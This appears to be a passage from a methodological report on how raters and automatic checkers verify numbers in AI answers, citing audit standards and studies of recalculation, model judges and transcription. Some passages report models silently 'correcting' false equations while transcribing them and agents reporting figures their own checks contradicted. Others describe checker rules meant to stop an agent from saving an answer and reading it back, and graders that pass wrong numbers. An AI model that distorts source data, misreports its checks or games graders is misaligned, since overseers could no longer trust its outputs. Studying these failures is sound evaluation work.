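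With 20 values, one error and a sample of five, the error has 15 chances in 20 of being outside the sample. The rater misses it 75% of the time and finds it 25% of the time. With three errors, all of them have to fall outside the sample:

15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 = 0.40

The rater therefore finds at least one error 60% of the time.

| Values checked, out of 20 | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
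|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 89% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% | 99% |

A rater who checks only a sample of the values will probably notice if many are wrong, but can easily miss a single error. If one of 20 values is wrong, the rater has to check 18 of them to have a 90% chance of finding it.

These figures also assume that the rater recognises every error in the sample. If the rater recognises only about 91% of them, the rate estimated for the basketball raters, the chance of catching a single error with five checks falls from 25% to 23%, and the chance of catching at least one of three falls from 60% to 56%. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, calls this problem "nonsampling risk". An auditor can examine every transaction and still fail to recognise a misstatement.

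A rater can't find a missing number by sampling the numbers in an answer. The PCAOB makes this point about unrecorded debts, which an auditor can't find by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from another source, such as payments made after the end of the year. Similarly, if a model's list of regional growth rates omits West, a rater will notice only by starting from the table and checking that each region is in the list.

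Raters can choose which values to recompute instead of sampling at random. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, lets auditors pick items that are suspicious, unusual or prone to error, or test everything when there are only a few large items. In a model's answer, the obvious candidates are values calculated from many cells, values with a doubtful denominator, and the number on which the conclusion depends. Checking these should catch more errors than a random sample of the same size, but the formula no longer applies, and the error rate among the chosen values is weak evidence about the rest. The PCAOB forbids auditors to project such results to the whole population.

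An auditor can estimate the total error in a set of items by scaling up the error found in a representative sample. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000 and compares it with the largest misstatement that would be tolerable in the accounts. This method suits a developer who wants to estimate a model's error rate over thousands of answers. It is less useful to a rater with a single answer, because one wrong number may decide the judgement.

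### When is a check worth its cost?

People seem to check when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. A project that wants to decide this deliberately can use a similar rule. Let p be the chance that the number is wrong, d the chance that the check would catch the error, h the harm done if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. The rater should recompute if

p × d × h > c

Suppose recomputing a number takes two minutes and the rater earns $20 an hour, so each check costs about $0.67. If 5% of the numbers are wrong and the rater would catch 90% of the errors, recomputing is worthwhile when an undetected error would do more than about $15 of harm. If only 1% are wrong, the threshold rises to about $74.

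A quick check is worth doing even when an error would do much less harm. A 15-second check costs about 8 cents, and even if it catches only half of the errors, it pays for itself once the harm exceeds $3.33. If a number passes, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to 2.6%. Assuming a full recomputation would still catch 90% of the remaining errors, it is then worth doing only when the harm exceeds about $29, up from $15. So it makes sense to check most numbers quickly and fully recompute those that matter or fail the check.

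An individual rater would struggle to estimate most of the values in the formula, but the developer can estimate them from data. The developer can estimate p by recomputing a random sample of past answers, separately for each kind of question, such as those about clean spreadsheets or blurred scans. It can measure d by planting known errors and counting how many the raters find, and get c from logs of working time. A rater can refine the average p for a particular case, for example by noticing that a digit is hard to read.

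Harm is the hardest to estimate. A wrong growth rate does little damage in a casual question but a great deal in a loan application, and the rater often doesn't know how the answer will be used. The project should set the rule for its raters, perhaps by marking some questions as high stakes. The PCAOB asks auditors to make the same comparison, weighing the time and cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision. Auditors have to examine everything unless the comparison justifies accepting some uncertainty.

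### When two procedures agree

Agreement between two methods is not enough to show that a number is correct. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) studied how a team on an audit budget can choose among procedures for producing answers, such as keeping a model's draft or using the answer a second model gives after reading the draft. To find out which procedure does better, the team has to spend some of its budget on verified correct answers, which for numerical reports means recomputing the numbers from the source data.

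The team can save money by ignoring the cases where the procedures agree. If two procedures give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so checking that answer can't show which procedure is better. Bui and Mai's audit checks disagreements and stops once the chosen procedure is certain to be within an agreed margin of the best, whatever the remaining checks would show. On 700 multiple-choice questions, it needed an average of 223 verified answers to find a procedure within seven correct answers of the best. Checking in random order took 599. Checking the disagreements first took 250, so most of the reduction came from skipping the agreements.

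They then applied the method to 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. For each report, a model had to calculate the average size of the forecast error over 56 half-hour periods. It ran the calculation in a notebook, a document that mixes code with results, and then quoted a figure in the report. One procedure kept the quoted figure and the other copied the notebook's latest result.

The two figures matched in 43 reports and differed in five. Bui and Mai recomputed those five and found both figures wrong each time. In one case, the report's figure was 35.77 megawatts and the notebook's was −99.36, but the correct value was 40.34. An average of absolute errors can't be negative, so a range check would have ruled out the notebook's figure without any data. The five checks were enough to show that the two procedures were correct equally often over all 48 reports, whatever the correct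 values of the other 43 were.

Bui and Mai then recomputed the other 43 reports and found that both procedures gave the right figure in 8 and the same wrong figure in 35. Each procedure was therefore right on 8 of the 48 reports, or 17%. The five earlier checks had been enough to show that neither procedure was better, but not to show how often both were wrong.

Agreement between two results is weaker evidence that they are right if both could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who recomputes is right 91% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are wrong in at most 0.45% of cases and both are right in 86%, so when they agree they are right at least 99.5% of the time. In the electricity reports, matching figures were right 19% of the time. Both figures came from the same model's work, so if its notebook calculated the wrong statistic,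 an accurate copy of the result was wrong too. The model was a small one that ran locally and there were only 48 reports, so the 19% is weak evidence about stronger models. But shared errors can occur with any model, and with people too. For example, two raters who both make the mistake of averaging the four regional rates will agree on 12.8%.

A rater's result is most useful as evidence when it is independent of the model's. To keep it independent, the rater takes the cells from the table and chooses the formula before reading the model's working. Auditors call the opposite practice "circular auditing", in which the auditor bases an expected value on the company's own figure and then compares the two. The PCAOB proposed to forbid it in 2024.

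A check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, a risk that the decision rule above leaves out. In another of Bui and Mai's experiments, a small model answered questions about 512 short tables and got 154 right. When the same model reviewed those answers with instructions to do the calculation, it corrected 79 mistakes but spoiled 65 correct answers, for a net gain of 14. Human raters are presumably more reliable than this model, but a rater who miscalculates and trusts the result can also mark a right answer wrong. This is another reason to go back to the table before counting a mismatch against the model.

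### Differences due to rounding

Sometimes the rater and the model get different results because they started from different digits. The table shows West's sales as 17.4 million in 2024 and 21.1 million in 2025. Dividing these gives growth of 21.3%. But the company rounded both figures, so the 17.4 could stand for anything from 17.35 to 17.45 and the 21.1 for anything from 21.05 to 21.15. Growth is lowest if the first figure was really as high as possible and the second as low as possible:

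Lowest: 21.05 ÷ 17.45 − 1 = 20.6%

Highest: 21.15 ÷ 17.35 − 1 = 21.9%

A model that gives 21.7% may therefore be right if it had access to the unrounded figures. Spreadsheets often store more digits than they display, so a model that reads the file can calculate from digits the rater doesn't see. If the model was given only a picture of the table, it didn't have those digits, and 21.7% needs another explanation.

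The interval for total sales is much narrower, from 11.6% to 11.8%, because an error of 0.05 million matters less in a total of 120 million than in a region with 17 million. None of the four wrong growth rates falls inside that interval, so rounding can't explain them. Rounding doesn't affect the ranking by growth either, because East's growth is at most 20.1% and West's is at least 20.6%.

A calculation can also go wrong because someone rounds twice. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, found a published mean of 8.45 that should have been 8.44. The statistics program had rounded the original value, 8.4448, to 8.445, and the researcher then rounded that to 8.45. Raters can avoid this by rounding only at the end. When two results differ by one in the last place, the difference may come from double rounding.

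### Denominators and ties

Two people can also do different calculations and both be right if the question doesn't specify which one to use. North's sales rose by 7.5 million while the total rose by 14.0 million, so North accounted for 54% of the net increase. But that total includes South's decline of 1.7 million. The three regions that grew gained 15.7 million between them, and North's share of that is 48%. A model that answers 48% hasn't made a formula error unless the question or the project's guidelines require the net increase. The answer may still deserve a lower mark if it doesn't specify the denominator.

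Rankings are ambiguous when values are equal. If East had sold 29.8 million in 2025, the same as South, an answer could put either of them second. West, the next region, would be fourth if the ranking counts the regions ahead of it, and third if it counts the distinct values ahead of it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long data analyses, accepts tied items in any order, but only if their values are exactly equal. Values that are equal in a rounded table may differ in the underlying data.

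### Why a fixed tolerance doesn't settle it

A fixed tolerance, such as the 5% in MedCalc-Bench, avoids these questions. According to *ChartAgent* (2025), 5% is also the standard for questions about charts. A 5% tolerance makes some sense when a model has to estimate the height of an unlabelled bar, but it works badly for numbers in a table.

| Quantity | Value from the table | Accepted within 5% | Problem |
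|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales, 2025 | 134.0 million | 127.3 to 140.7 | Accepts 135.8, the result of misreading North |
| North's share, 2025 | 41.6% | 39.5% to 43.6% | Accepts 40.2%, the share in 2024 |
| Change in North's share | 1.4 points | 1.33 to 1.47 | Rejects 1.5, which unrounded data could give |

A tolerance of 5% is thus too loose for the first two quantities and too strict for the third. It's also far too loose for years, since any year from 1924 to 2126 is within 5% of 2025. *ChartQAPro* (2025), another chart test, therefore requires an exact match for years but keeps the 5% rule for other numbers.

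Other tests set a separate tolerance for each question. *LongDS-Bench* applies a tolerance only where the reference answer states one. It treats 25.76 and 25.7600 as the same but marks 0.12 wrong if the reference is 0.125. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced its single rule for numbers with an accepted range for each question. It requires an exact match for counts of up to 50 items and for quantities that are exact by nature. Setting tolerances this way takes more work than using one percentage for everything, but a developer does it only once per question, and raters no longer have to guess how close an answer must be.

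A loose tolerance also favours the model. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of AI systems that write database queries, the researchers' own scoring program passed 19 answers that the official test marked wrong and failed none that the test marked right. All 19 passed only because of the program's tolerance. This raised one system's score on the hard questions by 5.7 percentage points and another's by 3.0, so it also affected the comparison between them.

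Accountants have their own rule of thumb that misstatements under 5% don't matter. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accept it only as a first step. Their *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) lists reasons why a smaller error may still matter, such as hiding a change in a trend or turning a loss into a profit. If total sales fell from 120.0 to 119.5 million and a model read the second figure as 120.5, it would be off by less than 1% but would report 0.4% growth instead of a 0.4% decline. The SEC staff also consider whether an item can be measured precisely or is an estimate, which is a good reason to treat a printed table more strictly than a chart.

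### From a mismatch to a verdict

When two pieces of evidence disagree, the PCAOB requires auditors to do whatever is necessary to resolve the inconsistency and to consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. It also distinguishes recalculation, checking the mathematical accuracy of information, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff originally performed. Redoing the division in a model's answer is recalculation, which can't reveal a misread cell. Auditors face the same limit, so they must also test whether the company's information is accurate and complete.

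The PCAOB tells auditors who use plausibility checks to decide in advance how large a difference they'll accept without investigating, so that small differences don't take up too much time. Raters would benefit from the same rule, because a rater who decides after seeing the two numbers can too easily excuse a difference in an answer that otherwise looks good.

Researchers who check published statistics have worked out in more detail which mismatches count. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues used a program called statcheck to recalculate more than 250,000 p-values for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. Papers normally print the p-value next to the test statistic and the degrees of freedom,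 the two numbers needed to calculate it.

Statcheck allows for rounding in the same way as the interval for West. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below .05. Recalculating from exactly 2.0 gives .055, which is above .05. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613. Statcheck accepts the report because part of that range is below .05. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, an earlier study that checked for such errors partly by hand, made the same allowance.

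Even so, about half of the papers with such tests contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. One in eight contained a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. Nuijten and colleagues report these serious cases separately. A project could likewise separate mismatches that change an answer's conclusion from those that change only a digit.

Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck's results with the earlier study's on the same 49 articles. Statcheck flagged 56 of the 775 results it could read, but about two in five of those flags were not miscalculations. In 11 cases, the paper had printed the p-value as .000, which statcheck counts as wrong because a p-value can't be exactly zero. In another 11, the earlier study had accounted for corrections for multiple tests and statcheck had not. Statcheck also missed about a third of the results that people had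 found, many of them because they were in tables.

A rater can use the GRIM test to find an error without recalculating from the data or even seeing the responses. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, and the mean is that number divided by 28. Brown and Heathers give the example of a reported mean of 5.19. A total of 145 gives 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can produce 5.19. Similarly, if a model calculates that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement, and 847 is the right denominator, the percentage must be wrong, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

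With 100 or more people, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect an error. When a mean fails the test, something is usually wrong. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible value in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test. They asked for the data behind 21 of these and were able to check nine, all of which contained real errors. The causes included misreported sample sizes, missing answers and, in one case, a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells. But in one of the nine, some of the values only looked impossible because Brown and Heathers had missed that the score was an average of several questions.

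*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects cases of that kind. In one dispute, critics called several means impossible after dividing by the number of participants. The researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, so the correct denominator was two or three times as large, which made some of the means possible. The result can also depend on whether a final zero is missing. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the researcher rounded to one decimal place, but not if they rounded to two and left the zero off 3.40.

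The paper recommends stating the condition along with the finding, for example that the mean is impossible *if* the answers were whole numbers and the sample size is right. Raters could write their notes the same way, as in "48% is wrong if the question asks for North's share of the net increase." A reviewer who knows what the question meant can then decide whether 48% is wrong without repeating the calculation.

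## Can a program or another model do the recomputing?

A program can do the arithmetic in an answer faster and more reliably than a rater, but it needs instructions on which numbers to use and how to combine them. The model that wrote the answer usually supplies these, so the check can repeat the model's mistakes.

Researchers have built four kinds of automatic checker. The table shows how each would test "total sales grew 11.7%".

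| Checker | How it tests the claim |
|---|---|
| Lookup of stored values | Searches the table, or the model's files, for a value that rounds to 11.7 |
| Recalculation from a recipe | Runs a short program that calculates growth from 120.0 and 134.0, then compares the result with 11.7 |
| Model auditor | Gives another model the finished text and the data, and has it look for wrong numbers |
| Process reward model | Scores each step of the working, such as finding the Total row, and combines the scores |

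A lookup is the simplest of these, but it works badly for computed values. The correct growth rate, 11.7%, isn't in the sales table, so a lookup would flag it. It would also accept "West grew 17.4%" when West actually grew 21.3%, because the table lists West's 2024 sales as 17.4 million.

### Recalculating from a recipe

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) checks research papers that AI agents write from experimental data. Whenever an agent adds or changes a number, it also writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw data files. Each recipe has a one-line description of what it calculates. PaperAnchor runs the recipe and compares the result with the number in the text.

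The number passes if the recalculated value rounds to it. If r is the unrounded result of the recipe, v the number in the text and d its number of decimal places, the rule is

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For the growth in total sales, r is 11.667 and d is 1, so v can differ from r by at most 0.05. A claim of 11.7% passes, with a difference of 0.033, and a claim of 11.6% fails, with a difference of 0.067. A claim of "about 12%" would also pass, because the allowed difference depends on how precise the stated number is. This avoids the trouble with a fixed 5% tolerance.

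Other rules make cheating harder. The recipe must read at least one raw data file, and the files it reads must be unchanged since the start of the session, so the agent can't save an answer to a file and read it back. The recipe also can't contain the printed number or round its own result.

A mistake in *TaTToo* shows what such a check could catch. The paper reports that the last stage of training raised average accuracy on three tasks from 72.3% to 78.5%, a gain of 10.2%, but those averages give a gain of 8.6%. The scores in the paper's table average 56.5% and 62.3%, which gives 10.2%, so the reported gain is probably right and the two reported averages wrong. A recipe that averaged the scores would have flagged both averages.

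### How many errors each checker caught

Nguyen and Bagci had AI agents revise papers based on ten research projects. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers, and the researchers drew a random sample of 300. Two Claude models separately checked the sample against the raw data, without seeing any recipes. About 4% of the numbers were wrong according to both models. The mistakes were mostly small and plausible, such as a rounding slip or a different denominator. In one case, an agent reported 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24.

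The two auditing models agreed on 13 errors and 193 correct numbers. People then recalculated 122 numbers, including all the doubtful cases, and found 16 errors.

| Checker | Errors caught, of the 13 both models found | Correct numbers flagged, of 193 | Errors caught, of the 16 people found | False alarms among the 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1 | 22 | 3 | 8 |
| Recalculation | 12 | 24 | 14 | 27 |
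| Audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

The lookup did badly because the agents were calculating new results that no file contained, so most of the numbers it flagged were correct.

Recalculation was much better than the lookup, but only a third of its 36 flags against the models' labels were real errors. It is still useful, because someone who checked only the flagged numbers would check 36 out of 206 and find 12 of the 13 errors. With the lookup, they would check 23 numbers and find one error.

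The results for the Opus audit slightly overstate how well it performed. The model gave each number a probability of being wrong, and the researchers chose the cut-off afterwards so that the audit flagged no more correct numbers than recalculation did. The audit and recalculation also missed different errors. For example, the audit gave only a 5% chance of error to a figure of −3.0% that should have been −3.05%, which recalculation catches easily. Together the two methods caught all 16 errors that people had found, with 31 false alarms.

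The models' labels were imperfect. Of the 13 errors that both models agreed on, people judged that three were not errors. People also found two errors that both models had missed but recalculation had caught.

### A recipe for the wrong quantity

Recalculation missed two of the 16 errors because their recipes calculated something close to, but not the same as, what the sentence described. One paper reported 14 series of data when there were only 12, because two entries were variants of series already listed. The recipe counted the entries and got 14, so the number passed. The other error was in a percentage, for which the recipe used a slightly different denominator from the one the sentence described.

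The same thing can happen with the sales table if a model divides the increase by the 2025 total and writes a recipe that does the same. The recipe gives 10.448, so "total sales grew 10.4%" passes. The 12.8% figure passes if the recipe averages the regional rates, and the 10.0% figure passes if the recipe leaves out West. Running a recipe catches arithmetic errors, but not formula or selection errors that the recipe repeats.

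A recipe makes these errors easier for a person to find because it states the cells and the formula, but it can also mislead whoever reads it. In an earlier audit by Nguyen and Bagci, the auditing model could see the recipes. A second audit without the recipes contradicted 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe for a neighbouring quantity. It is therefore safer to choose the formula before reading the recipe.

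### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number can be in an AI agent's files and still be the wrong one for the sentence that uses it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found that 53 lacked proper support. Six of those were missing from the files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this second kind.

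In one paper, an agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another paper gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching value was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. In the terms used for the sales table, these are selection errors.

A lookup accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It would do little better at catching invented ones, because when the researchers slightly changed the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files, which can contain thousands of values. A single table would produce far fewer chance matches, but a lookup could still accept a plausible value from a nearby cell, such as the same column in the next row.

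Alfaqeeh and colleagues improved on the lookup by also comparing words. Their checker measures how well the words around a number in the paper, or its row and column labels, match the label of the stored value. It then repeats the test with up to ten nearby values and certifies the number only if the stored value scores higher than all of them. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) had the right source.

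But the checker certified only about a third of the numbers that had a source. In a new set of papers, 57% of the numbers it didn't certify were properly supported. A rater should therefore treat an uncertified number as unchecked rather than wrong.

The researchers also gave the evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The word-matching checker accepted seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. Of the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were right. A project could accept numbers that pass both checks with little further work and send the rest to a person.

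Roughly a quarter of the numbers in these papers were unsupported, compared with the 4% that Nguyen and Bagci found wrong. The figures measure different things, since an unsupported number can be correct if the agent calculated it without saving the result. Nguyen and Bagci's agents also revised papers using existing results, while the others had to plan and run whole projects. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate in answers about a single table.

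### Finding an error without lowering the score

A checker that finds a wrong number may still give the text a good score. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, and had three Claude models review the results. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, the drop was smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

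The reviewers may not have noticed as many errors as this suggests, because a review can quote a wrong number in its summary without questioning it. But the scores also changed little in response to much larger faults. When the researchers removed the experiments and every table, the strongest model took off about six points and the smallest took off none.

Comparing two versions worked much better. In a pilot, models compared the original paper with the version that had five wrong numbers and preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs. Raters often compare two answers as well, and if one gives 11.7% and the other 12.8%, they have a good reason to calculate the figure themselves. If both answers give 12.8%, raters get no such warning.

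Model judges may also respond to qualities other than correctness. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models judging pairs of mathematics solutions tended to favour the one from the stronger model, even when its answer was wrong. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of the judgements from simple features of the text, such as its parts of speech, which don't show whether the calculation is right.

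Programs can give too much credit as well. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that the data company Scale AI had generated to grade office documents. All of them gave full marks to the correct documents. The researchers then changed the most important number in each of 38 documents, and no program failed the altered version. In 25 cases the program missed the change. In the other 13 it found the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because that number was one of many items in a weighted average.

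Shi and colleagues recommend failing a document outright if its headline number is wrong. They also recommend testing every checker on deliberately corrupted documents. This test is a sensible minimum, because testing only on correct documents would not expose a checker that passes everything.

### Running the check without waiting to be asked

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when a check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each draft. An average of 3.08 planted errors per paper remained with no check, and 2.96 remained when Claude could choose whether to call the checker.

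When the check ran automatically after each edit and reported the recalculated value, no errors remained. Refusing any edit that contained a failing number worked equally well but took more than twice as many turns. The refusals alone did little to make the agent more careful, since refusing edits at random, without checking anything, left 2.71 errors per paper.

With the optional check, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven of the planted errors in place and Claude Opus 5.5 left none. The researchers didn't test either model without a check, so these results may not be due to it. People can ignore optional checks too, and most of those who tried the spreadsheet agent PISTA ignored its display of formulas.

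These conditions were favourable because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. An automatic check wouldn't have removed an error that was also in the recipe. But the agents accepted the recalculated values even when this made the paper's results less impressive, and even after being told to protect those results.

The agents also added fewer new numbers when recipes were required, between 10 and 13 per paper instead of about 31, so error counts with and without the requirement aren't directly comparable.

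### Scoring the steps

A process reward model scores every step of an answer. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, and sometimes to train the model that writes them.

*TaTToo* examines where existing process reward models fail on tables. It groups the errors in 500 wrong answers both by type and by the step in which they occurred. Retrieving rows or columns accounted for 47.7% of the errors, and using the retrieved content for another 34.3%. In one example, a model that had to add up the ratings of several television episodes left out the last one, and the process reward model didn't detect the omission.

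They then tested whether a process reward model with 72 billion parameters could recognise wrongly retrieved cells. In 500 responses, they replaced the retrieved part of the table with a random part of the same table. The reward model's scores were distributed almost exactly as before. In the sales example, it would score a first step that retrieves North's sales as highly as one that retrieves the Total row, although the question is about total growth. The reward model was built for mathematics, where the problem usually states the relevant numbers, so they don't have to be found in a table.

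A second problem is that a model often uses a cell many steps after retrieving it, and by then both the model and the process reward model may give little attention to the earlier step. When the researchers repeated the retrieved cells before each later step, the process reward model chose better answers.

The researchers' own process reward model uses two tools while it scores: one fetches rows and cells from the table, and the other runs Python or SQL code for calculations. The researchers trained it on more than 60,000 examples in which tool calls replaced written lookups and sums. In a second training stage, they rewarded it for giving the right score and for correctly using what the tools returned. It can therefore fetch the Total row and compare it with the step, instead of scoring the step only on whether it sounds reasonable.

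The gain was real but modest. A smaller model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of numerical questions about tables, and different methods chose one:

| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 66.5% |
| Existing process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 75.3% |
| TaTToo, 8 billion parameters | 78.1% |
| TaTToo without the training reward for using tools | 74.6% |

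Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, also found that running code helps. On questions about Wikipedia tables, one small process reward model judged 91.4% of steps correctly with code and 81.0% without. They examined 60 steps on which the two versions disagreed, and the version with code was right on 43. When it was wrong, the code had often fetched far too much of the table, or had counted the header as a row in one place but not in another. In the sales table, the header mistake would return North's figures instead of South's.

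But judging steps more accurately didn't reliably lead to choosing better answers. Tang and colleagues found only a weak relation between an answer's average step score and its correctness. An average gives every step equal weight, even those that don't affect the result. Steps in answers about tables are also loosely connected, so an error in one may have no effect on the others.

Suppose one answer reads all ten sales figures correctly but divides by the wrong total and gets 10.4%. Another misreads one region's figure but never uses it, and gets 11.7%. Each answer has ten correct steps out of 11, so averaging the step scores rates them equally, even though only the second result is right. Scale AI's weighted averages had the same fault. When Tang and colleagues gave more weight to the final steps, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points on four sets of questions.

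*TaTToo* also averages the step scores, but its results look better, partly because of the choice of tests. Tang and colleagues' process reward model beat majority voting on the two sets of questions it was trained for, but did slightly worse than voting on two unfamiliar sets (53% against 56%, and 60% against 62%). Four of the five tests in *TaTToo* came from the same sources as its training questions or from closely related ones. On the fifth, it beat both majority voting and the 72-billion-parameter model, but one test is weak evidence that step scores work on unfamiliar tables.

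### When the table is an image

PaperAnchor reads raw data files. If the table is a scan or a photograph, a program first needs a transcription, usually made by a model. Suppose the model misreads North's 55.7 as 57.5, adds up the column, and reports that "total sales grew 13.2%". A recipe that computes the growth from the spreadsheet file gives 11.7% and exposes the error, but one that uses the model's transcription repeats the misreading and also gives 13.2%, so the check misses it.

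Hamdi, Tamasna and Paquet (2026) measured in *DenTab* how much this reduces accuracy. They collected images of tables from French dental estimates and asked models for sums, differences and other values. The models either calculated the answers themselves or wrote a short program for a computer to run. The table shows how often the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave the correct sum of a column.

| | Model calculates | Program calculates |
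|---|---|---|
| Starting from the image | 68.5% | 82.9% |
| Starting from a correct transcription | 76.8% | 95.9% |

The program improved the result by 14 points when it worked from the model's own transcription, and a correct transcription added another 13. Some of the improvement came from a simple rule that excluded subtotals from sums. In one example, the model counted a subtotal along with the rows above it and answered 180.00, while the program gave the correct 90.00. Writing the program is probably the easy part, since turning the reasoning into code caused only three of the 100 wrong answers that *CoReTab* examined.

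The strongest models also misread poor scans, not just fairly small ones like Qwen3-VL-32B. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents answer 70 questions using an archive of scanned US Treasury records. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got 64.8% right. Misread digits caused 36% of failures, more than any other cause. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones, and the agents usually confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9.

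A transcription can also contain the right digits in the wrong cells. In *TableVision*, Zhou and Snyder (2026) tested text-reading programs on clean pages of old election results. The best open-source program reproduced 99.0% of the digits but put only 83.7% of the numbers in the correct cell. A rater who glances at the transcription and sees familiar numbers could easily miss that some are in the wrong place.

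### Using printed totals to check a transcription

Zhou and Snyder's own system accepts a column only if its entries add up exactly to the total printed on the page, and it never changes a digit to make them match. It accepted 2,042 of 2,201 columns of Wisconsin election results. The researchers could compare 934 of the accepted sums with official returns, and 933 were right.

Some errors leave the sum unchanged, such as placing a whole column under the wrong candidate's name. The check also needs a transcription that is already nearly right. On three very poor pages, the open-source programs produced 23 columns that added up, but all of them were wrong.

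Checking a total works only if the model transcribes what is on the page, but models sometimes correct the arithmetic as they read. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) gave models images of false handwritten equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533. A model might transcribe this as 37 × 9 = 333, which is correct arithmetic but not what the page shows. The same model could read the 5 correctly when it had to read only that digit.

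Ordinary misreadings sometimes produce the correct equation by chance, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen. GPT-6 Luna corrected 31 equations in 900 readings, compared with about four expected by chance, and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 11, compared with 1.6. Nine of the ten open models also corrected more equations than chance would explain. When the equations were typed text instead of images, the open models corrected at most 0.7% of them.

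These were single handwritten equations, and models may behave differently with printed tables. But if a model changes a digit so that a column adds up, the recomputed total will match and the mistake in the original document will go unnoticed.

The agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* tended to make the opposite mistake. In seven tasks, the printed figure contradicted the table's totals, and the answer key followed the totals. The agents got only 24% of these right, compared with 41% of the other tasks. In 30 failed replies, the agent's check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway. Projects need a rule for such pages, because the amount shown in the table can differ from the true amount.

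### What is left for a person

When the source is an image, a rater still has to compare the transcription with the page, even if a program does all the arithmetic. Growth calculated from the Total row requires checking two cells, while a sum of 30 rows requires checking 30 cells and confirming that no row is missing. The rater also has to decide whether the recipe calculates the quantity described in the sentence.

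A second model can't fully replace this comparison, because models often misread the same digits. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, 62% of the wrong numbers matched another agent's answer, and the most common answer was wrong on 20 of the 70 tasks. A program is safer even for comparing an answer with a known correct value. A model judge that had the answer key passed 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off.

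Programs can point the rater to cells that may be wrong. *TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used simple rules to find suspicious cells in tables that a model had rebuilt from plain text. The rules flag a cell that contains two numbers, for example, or a number such as 12,345 that has been split into 12 in one cell and 345 in the next. In a study with 21 people, participants preferred the resulting tables for ease of checking and correction in over 60% of cases, but this doesn't show that they found more errors.

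Some transcription errors matter more than others, so it makes sense to check the cells that the recipe uses first. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) criticises the usual measures of transcription accuracy for treating all wrong characters alike. A misspelt region name may do no harm, while one wrong digit in a total can change the conclusion. If the claim depends on colour, the rater has to look at the picture, because a plain transcription leaves out the colours. Jiang and colleagues found that colour remained a major source of error for every model they examined, mostly in counting coloured cells.

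People don't always read a damaged page better than a machine. In one of Zhou and Snyder's examples, a typist and the machine both read a broken 42 as 12, but the printed total shows that it has to be 42. In a Treasury record from 1945, a faint 8 looked like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts got it wrong. Two subtractions and a sum of other figures in the same table confirm the 8. When a rater can't make out a digit, they may still be able to calculate it from other figures in the table.

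## What does a wrong number that raters accept teach a model?

When a rater accepts the wrong figure in "total sales grew 12.8%", training can teach the model to write more answers like it. The damage depends on how often raters miss the error and which answer they prefer when they do.

### From preferences to a reward gap

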